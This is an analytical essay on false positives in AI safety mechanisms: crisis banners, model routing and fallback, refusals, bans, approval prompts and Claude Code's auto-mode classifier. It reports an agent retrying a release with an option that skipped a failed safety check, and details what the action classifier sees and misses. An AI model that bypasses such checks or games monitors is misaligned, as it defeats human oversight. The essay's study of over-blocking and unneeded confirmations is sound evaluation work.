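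If each flag blocked the message, all those harmless messages would go unanswered. With a banner, the same mistakes only put a helpline number beside normal answers, and the two-hour gap makes even that less frequent. The best threshold is p* = a / (a + m), where a is the harm from a false alarm and m is the harm from a missed crisis. Suppose m is 10,000, and a is 100 for a lost answer but 1 for an unnecessary banner. A block is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis is above about 1%, but a banner is worthwhile above about 0.01%.

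Whether to show a banner also depends on how the user is doing, and the user's own words are the best evidence of that, so the trigger doesn't need to predict the model's answer. Blocking would be a poor response even when the trigger is right, because a person in crisis would get no reply. Still, people who see many irrelevant banners may stop reading them.

### Switching models in sensitive conversations

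In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

By the end of the month, the company was testing the router on a wider range of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder pointed out that the original plan had mentioned only acute distress, and that users who didn't ask might never notice a switch.

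Many paying subscribers were furious, according to TechRadar. They had chosen GPT-4o or another model and wanted to keep it when a conversation became emotional. Turley acknowledged the strong reactions. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve the system.

The router may well have helped people who were in danger. In OpenAI's tests on 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But this comparison doesn't measure how accurately the router chose which conversations to switch. Someone grieving for a pet doesn't need a model that is better at handling suicidal intent, and may dislike a sudden change of tone. OpenAI didn't report how many of the switched messages came from users like this.

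OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short, temporary notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. They are meant to help the model judge risk from more context. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

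That result is reassuring for most users, but everyday chats are a weak test for false positives. A crime writer's chats would be a better test, because a summary of last week's chat about a murder plot could make this week's question about sedatives look dangerous. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and the user may not know that a mistaken summary exists.

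### How fallback works in Claude's apps

Claude's fallback is much more visible than OpenAI's router was. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude's apps rerun the flagged request on an Opus model, show a notice that the model has changed, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

One false positive can affect the rest of a conversation, because after a switch the model picker stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. If the third message of a 30-message conversation sets off a classifier, a user who misses the notice gets 28 answers from the weaker model. Changing back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

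Sometimes the user has no obvious message to edit, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results, files and material from connected services. A user who asks for a summary of a large folder of documents could lose Fable because of a paragraph they have never seen.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose a weaker model themselves. This suits someone who would rather fix the wording than let another model take over a difficult task. Even when switching is on, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 rather than passing them to another model.

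The user can report a mistake by selecting "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reply or to review the request again. People whose legitimate work keeps triggering fallbacks can apply for the verification programmes, which is the closest thing to an appeal.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that, with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's systems sent requests they classified as a high cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that "your choice is not really your choice".

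For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the switch with a pause for a second check. Codex shows a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, and the message "This content can't be shown" replaces a blocked answer. Where the option appears, a user who doesn't want to wait can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. A high volume of requests that look risky can put the whole account under these checks for a time, and then even a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, may have to wait. The thumbs-down button doesn't lift account-level checks. OpenAI asks users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake to contact support with the time, the model and the request ID.

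### What an API customer receives

Companies that build products on Claude have their software send requests to the model through an API. Fallback is off there unless the developer sets it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the response the software gets without fallback. It has the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Other fields can give a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation.

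A program that checks only the status code will treat this as a successful answer. If the block came before any output, the answer is empty, and the program's users may see a blank space with no explanation. Anthropic gives the developer enough information to avoid this, but end users receive only what the developer passes on.

A developer can name up to three fallback models. If a classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the next model continues from the text already written, so the user gets a complete answer written by more than one model. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts from the beginning. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. This saves time, but a mistaken flag then affects those requests too.

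*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that every API call needs its own fallback setting. A "retry" button often builds a separate request, and if the developer forgets to include the setting there, the user gets a refusal only when using that button. When several agents work together, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the weaker model. The rest stay on Fable, so one part of a project may be worse than the others for no visible reason.

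Even with fallback switched on, users of other companies' software may not be told when it happens. According to a reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, a request that fell back still appeared as Fable 5, and the switch was visible only in the usage and billing breakdown.

False positives can also cost users money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026 it was charging for such requests in biology and the two other categories with the lowest false positive rates, to disrupt coordinated attacks. A biologist who sends a harmless question with a long document may pay for Fable to read the document and then for Opus to read it again and answer, although Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of the second reading.

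### Benchmark scores that mix two models

Fallback caused trouble for professional model testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes several attempts to evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026. Testers had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable's score.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back from Fable 5 to Opus, most of them science questions. With Opus's answers included, Fable 5 ranked first. Vals AI, another testing company, published two scores for Fable, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. This lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the ranking from second to 94th.

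The difference means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 38% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Fable's classifiers must have blocked at least that many, even though these are harmless exam questions. The difference also shows how well fallback can work for a user who just needs the right answer. The choice between fallback and refusal mattered far more to a scientist than to the average user.

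Fallback was less effective on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives agents extended projects, the testers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers who wanted to separate the two models' work had to search for it.

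Both ways of scoring are reasonable. A score with fallback is closer to what a customer gets, while a score on only the tasks where no trigger fired is closer to what the model can do. Either score can become outdated as soon as Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Testers could find these switches in the logs, but Anthropic originally planned to leave users no such record for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Fable 5's system card, a safety document published with the model on 9 June 2026, said that new safeguards would limit Claude's effectiveness on these requests. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

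*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main passage. Fable would keep answering, but the system might alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or use a lightly retrained version. The user would see no notice. Anthropic's reasons were that it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms.

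Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have noticed a large effect. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because companies that train language models are likely to be heavy users.

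Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI adds that critics expected trouble for academics who benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest.

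Other objections concerned the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples were much narrower, although a team training a large medical model might also need help with distributed training.

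Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, since outside developers still couldn't use Fable for the restricted work. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop the whole category.

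Anthropic's argument for its original choice of invisible safeguards also applies to other triggers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports the company's statement that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. The company said invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, which would have let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. After Anthropic reversed its choice, a spokesperson warned that users might experience more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

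The first part of the argument is sound. An attacker can learn something about where the boundary lies from each visible refusal, so the developer has a reason to add a safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's other classifiers. If there is no visible reaction, an attacker learns less, and the developer can let the trigger fire on fewer harmless requests.

But hiding the response makes each remaining mistake much worse. A researcher whose request visibly falls back can edit it, choose another model or report the error. With a hidden safeguard, she might spend a week on a training run based on deliberately poor advice. Anthropic would also lose the complaints that help it find false positives, so people outside the company would struggle to check the claim of "very few". Even people whose requests never triggered the safeguard would have to wonder about every weak answer on a related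 subject. Anthropic didn't publish a flag rate for the visible version, so the number of extra interruptions the change caused is unknown.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

A ban affects every kind of work the user does. Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and other breaches of its terms. To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form. Anthropic asks for patience and gives no deadline for its reply. People with individual accounts banned for usage violations can still log in to export their data, so they can keep their old conversations.

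Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that from July to December 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. About 4% of appeals succeeded, reversing about 0.14% of the bans. The 0.14% is not a false positive rate, because many people banned by mistake may not have appealed, operators of fake accounts had little reason to appeal, and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

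Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and an update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These totals include bans for reasons such as location, so they don't show how much of the increase came from safety triggers. If the share of mistaken bans stayed the same, though, about eight times as many people would need an appeal.

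A warning gives users a chance to change course before losing access. In 2025 Anthropic invited people to email its safety team if they thought a warning was mistaken. For API customers, it based warnings on activity across the whole account, so a company could receive a warning because of a few of its thousands of users. OpenAI also accepts appeals, and asks for account details and relevant context about how the person was using the service.

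### Settings for administrators

An appeal asks the AI company to reconsider. Some products instead let the customer loosen the trigger. Slack, the workplace messaging service, offers three levels of content filtering for its AI assistant, search and workflow builder:

- Maximum also aims to block profiling of employees, for example by performance or protected characteristics.
- Default aims to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
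- None removes these filters but leaves Slack's other protections in place, such as its checks for phishing links.

Slack says administrators may want to change the level to meet internal policies or local regulations, or because the filters are blocking legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. An administrator has context that the filter can't verify. At a security company, a search for "credential theft" is probably part of someone's job, and a human resources team may have good reason to ask about performance.

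The setting is crude, however. If the default filters keep blocking a security team's searches, the only looser choice is None, which also removes the filters for hate speech and sexual content. Separate controls for each subject would let the administrator fix one kind of false positive without removing the other filters. An employee whose search is blocked can't change the filter, but can at least ask a colleague who understands the work.

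## Asking the user to approve an agent's actions

Filters like Slack's act on text, but an agent can also delete files, send messages and spend money. The simplest action trigger is a fixed rule that makes the agent stop before certain kinds of step and show an approval prompt, a message asking the user to allow or refuse the step.

### Claude Code's manual mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It can read files in its working folders and start a helper agent without asking. This mode used to be the default, but since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

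Users can loosen or tighten the rule. One setting lets file edits and common file commands run without a prompt. An allow rule approves a particular command in advance, and a deny rule blocks one in every mode. Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. Even in this mode, Claude Code by default asks before running commands it recognises as deleting critical folders.

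Mistral, a French AI company, has a similar rule for its agent, Work. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

The software around the model enforces Claude Code's rule, so the approval prompt appears whether or not the model rates the step as risky. Hidden instructions on a web page might cause the model to attempt a command, but the user still has to approve it before it runs.

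### OpenAI's rules for purchases and emails

OpenAI's rules depend more on the model, which the company trains to follow a written confirmation policy. The policy is part of the model's instructions, and developers can change it for their own products. This approach goes back to Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes how the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. Buying the wrong shoes, for instance, would inconvenience the user, so Operator had to ask before completing a purchase.

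A guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, now recommends three levels:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Financial transactions; sending or posting anything on the user's behalf; deleting data; installing newly downloaded software |
| Go ahead if the original request explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site; uploading or renaming files; sharing sensitive data for a use the user approved |

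Under the guide, the agent should also do as much safe work as it can before asking, combine imminent risky steps into one request for approval, and explain the risk. It should ask before typing sensitive data into a form, because typing the data already counts as sharing it. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, so an email telling the agent to go ahead is not enough.

In its own products, OpenAI applies its strictest approval rule to purchases. Its personal agents, called dots, can pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set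 spending limits and approve some purchases in advance.

Users have more choice with connected apps such as email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a setting that makes ChatGPT always ask for approval and others that let it read, take low-risk actions, or do everything without asking. Not every account or app offers all of these settings. Actions that may need extra review include sending an email and making a purchase. Dots come with built-in rules, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

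### How reliably OpenAI's agents ask

A rule that tells the model to ask for approval can fail because the model may act without asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required approval, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of limitations in the test. The rates for three critical kinds of action were higher, at 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions.

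OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports confirmation scores of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for confirmations in general. If these scores are the shares of cases in which the model asked for confirmation, GPT-5.5 sent about one in 50 high-stakes messages in the test without asking.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead measured outcomes by giving models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, and counting unintended results such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. Adding the confirmation policy cut the overall rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy apparently helps most with models that make more mistakes without it. Even with the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%, though OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

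Testers of dots also found weaknesses in how the agents asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask.

All these tests measure missing confirmations or their consequences, so a model that asked before every click would do very well on them. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.4 Thinking, however, included a test for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI grouped with deceptive behaviours. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, but the quoted announcement gives no rate.

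### Why most prompts are needless

A fixed rule depends only on the type of action, and most types include both trivial and disastrous examples. The same command can delete a scratch file that the agent made a minute ago or the only copy of someone's thesis. An email can confirm lunch or accept a contract. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the user asked for, who owns the file and whether a backup exists. A fixed rule doesn't use this information, so the agent has to ask for approval every time.

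By default, OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, and these actions are often mundane network requests or simple scripts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough illustration of OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions. In manual mode, Codex would have needed the user's approval for 720 of them. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of those.

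If the reviewer was always right and nothing inside the sandbox was harmful, the fixed rule had a false positive rate of about 7.1% and a precision of about 1%. A false alarm is less of a problem than a blocked answer if the user is there to approve the action with one click. Because the rule flagged 7.2% of actions, the agent would stop after about 14 actions on average. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its default rules made it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

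Trębacz and colleagues point out that the ratio depends on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. Someone who mostly edits local files will see fewer prompts than someone whose work constantly needs the network.

### Approving almost everything

In March 2026, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

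Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands without reading them. The approval rate alone can't establish this, since attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were safe. The rise since March could mean that users became more careless or that the model proposed better commands.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of frustration. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

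Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

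Needless prompts can therefore reduce protection as well as waste time, because a user who is tired of approving harmless scripts writes a rule that also approves harmful ones. The 97% figure leaves out these automatic approvals, since it covers only the prompts that people still see.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

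Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The margin of error for the testers' figure is about two percentage points either way.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

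Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may be partly because people who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more careless testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

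About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue during the study can't explain most of the failures. The testers may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or they may not have understood the commands.

Some features of the study probably made people look worse than they are. The code wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose, and they might reasonably have thought that deleting things in a practice environment does no harm. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and Anthropic chose commands it considered clearly dangerous. Real users might miss more of the commands whose danger is subtle.

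Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so it's hard to judge how obvious they were or whether they suited the classifier. It also doesn't report how often testers refused routine commands. Their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands means they noticed some danger if they refused only about 3% of routine ones, as ordinary users do, but it means they were guessing if they refused 13%.

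The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these doubts to reverse easily, at least for testers like these. It is weaker evidence about a programmer protecting her own company's database.

A second comparison from Anthropic used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, where "serious" meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these aren't rates for ordinary use.

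### Older research on warnings

Long before coding agents, researchers studied habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions that Android then showed people before they installed an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents could correctly answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Poor understanding may therefore matter as much as habituation, and a shell command is harder to understand than "can access your contacts".

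Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured the effect more directly in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing. Warnings whose appearance kept changing held attention better. In a later field experiment, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed phone users for three weeks and found that the users heeded permission warnings less over time. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed this decline.

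But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed browser records of more than 25 million warnings. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and about a tenth in Firefox. These rates are far below the 97% for Claude Code, which suggests that approving prompts doesn't have to become a reflex.

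### Fewer prompts in better places

The behavior of Claude Code users supports this view. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users who approve commands with little thought are evidently willing to stop and think about plans, which are easier to read and come less often. Rejecting a plan early also saves work.

The value of a prompt depends on that willingness. The earlier threshold, a / (a + m), weighs the cost of a false alarm (a) against that of a miss (m). An approval prompt prevents harm only if the user notices the danger. If r is the chance of that, the threshold becomes

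p* = a / (a + r × m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless prompt, the threshold for a user who notices everything is about 0.1%, as before. If r is 17%, as it was early in the sessions in Anthropic's study, the threshold is about 0.6%, and if r is 5%, it is about 2%. An inattentive user should therefore get fewer prompts, each for an action more likely to be harmful. If repetition lowers r, each needless prompt also makes the user less likely to notice a harmful action at a later prompt, an effect that the formula leaves out.

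OpenAI's advice to delay and combine questions follows this logic, and so does ChatGPT Wallet. A shopper sees few such prompts in a day and can understand a price and a list of items. Giving a fingerprint also takes some effort, though people can do it as absent-mindedly as they click. It would help to know how often users catch a wrong item or an inflated total in these prompts.

The 39% shows that users read plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step, since they probably reject many plans because they want a different approach. Plan review also can't cover steps that the agent improvises later. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A user who had approved a plan to release the software would not have seen that step.

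Individual actions therefore still need a separate check, but the user doesn't have to do all of the checking. Anthropic accepts that its classifier is arguably a step backwards if it replaces a person who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

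## Automatic checks on an agent's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in March 2026, a classifier, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. A false positive can therefore stop a step the agent needed, possibly while the user is asleep, whereas in manual mode the user only has to click to approve the step.

### Which actions reach the classifier

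Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. The user's allow, ask and deny rules come first. Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, which the user can review later through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes elsewhere on the machine, goes to a classifier.

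Anthropic limits these exemptions. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that approves any Python command. Edits to sensitive files, such as Git's internal records or the scripts that run when a terminal opens, go to the classifier even if the files are in the working folder.

A trigger can wrongly block only the actions it checks, so false blocks will be rare in a session spent reading and editing source code, which involves few checks. But the classifier will run constantly when someone uses the agent to deploy software or manage servers.

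### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file (standing instructions for Claude) and Claude's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes Claude's messages to the user and all tool results from the classifier's input, so neither Claude's justifications nor hostile instructions on a web page can sway the verdict.

In Anthropic's tests, adding Claude's messages and the tool outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages are important for preventing false positives.

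Leaving out the tool outputs causes some false positives by design. Suppose Claude looks up the location of a temporary folder, stores it in a variable and runs a command to delete whatever the variable names. The classifier can't see the result of the lookup, so a rule requires it to block the deletion. Claude can clear the block by repeating the command with the full path written out. Claude Code now also supplies some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

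The classifier first compares the action with a list of block rules, which had more than twenty entries in March and has grown since. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting outside trusted systems, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. The classifier then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and for signs that the user authorised the action. The standard for authorisation is strict, so "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

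By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the project's configured remote repositories. Anthropic warns that it will block pushes to a company's other repositories, or uploads to a team's cloud storage, until someone adds them to the settings. New customers can therefore expect false blocks that a few lines of configuration would prevent.

### A fast check and a slower one

The first stage answers yes or no with a single token, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first. This is a cascade like those that screen chats, except that the same model does both jobs. Anthropic's article of March 2026 reports these error rates:

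| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that overreached | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second cleared all but about 40. The second stage also cleared about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first had caught. It clears harmless actions much more often than dangerous ones, but removing false positives this way also reduces protection somewhat.

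The 17% is presumably nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.4% is based on a large sample, but all of it comes from employees of one AI company. Anthropic also doesn't say how it decided which blocked actions were harmless, or whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

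*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher share of missed actions. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 22 of 111 safe actions, or 19.8%, about 50 times Anthropic's rate. The tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, such as similarly named computing jobs belonging to different people, so 19.8% isn't an estimate for everyday work. False blocks were more common in high-impact settings, such as live systems (16 of 46 safe actions), than in low-impact ones (6 of 65), so people who maintain live systems probably encounter them more often than other users.

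### Updates since March

Anthropic's later figures mostly concern missed actions. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither this result nor the study with 1,053 paid testers includes a new false positive rate.

Some rules have become looser and others stricter. Early versions blocked every direct push to a project's main branch, while current ones generally allow them. But newer versions block Claude from deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern rather than by name, even though such deletions are often harmless. The false positive rate today could therefore be higher or lower than 0.4%.

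One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block. This shows only that at most about 10% of those sessions had a false block, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks.

A false positive rate of 0.4% means that the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, but a much larger share of its blocks may be mistaken. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous and the classifier caught eight, about 40 of its 48 blocks would be mistaken. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from several other agent monitors concerned safe sequences of actions.

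### How false blocks add up over a long task

If a trigger wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task of n harmless actions is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Actions in the task | Average number of false blocks at 0.4% | Chance of at least one at 0.4% | Chance of at least one at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% | 59% |
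| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | Almost 100% |

With the first stage alone, even a ten-action task would usually hit a false block. Adding the second stage makes false blocks fairly unlikely in short tasks, but a 200-action task still has a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^200).

The calculation should count only the kinds of action that the 0.4% rate covers. If Anthropic measured that rate on actions that reach the classifier, and 120 of the 200 actions are reads and edits that skip it, the remaining 80 give a 27% chance.

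Errors also tend to repeat. If the settings don't list a company's cloud storage as trusted, the classifier may block every upload to it. At the same average rate of false blocks, this repetition would leave more tasks with none and a few with many. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

### What the agent does after a block

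When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and keeps working. It is instructed to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. For example, if the classifier stops Claude from deleting every file that matches a pattern, Claude might delete three named files instead. Anthropic says a false positive therefore leads to "a single retry", after which Claude usually finds another path, but it doesn't publish how often that happens.

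Suppose a retry takes one minute, while a halted task waits 30 minutes for the user to notice. If every false block halted the task, a 200-action task with an average of 0.8 false blocks would lose an average of 24 minutes (0.8 × 30). With the same number of false blocks, the average loss would be about three minutes if Claude recovered from nine in ten by retrying.

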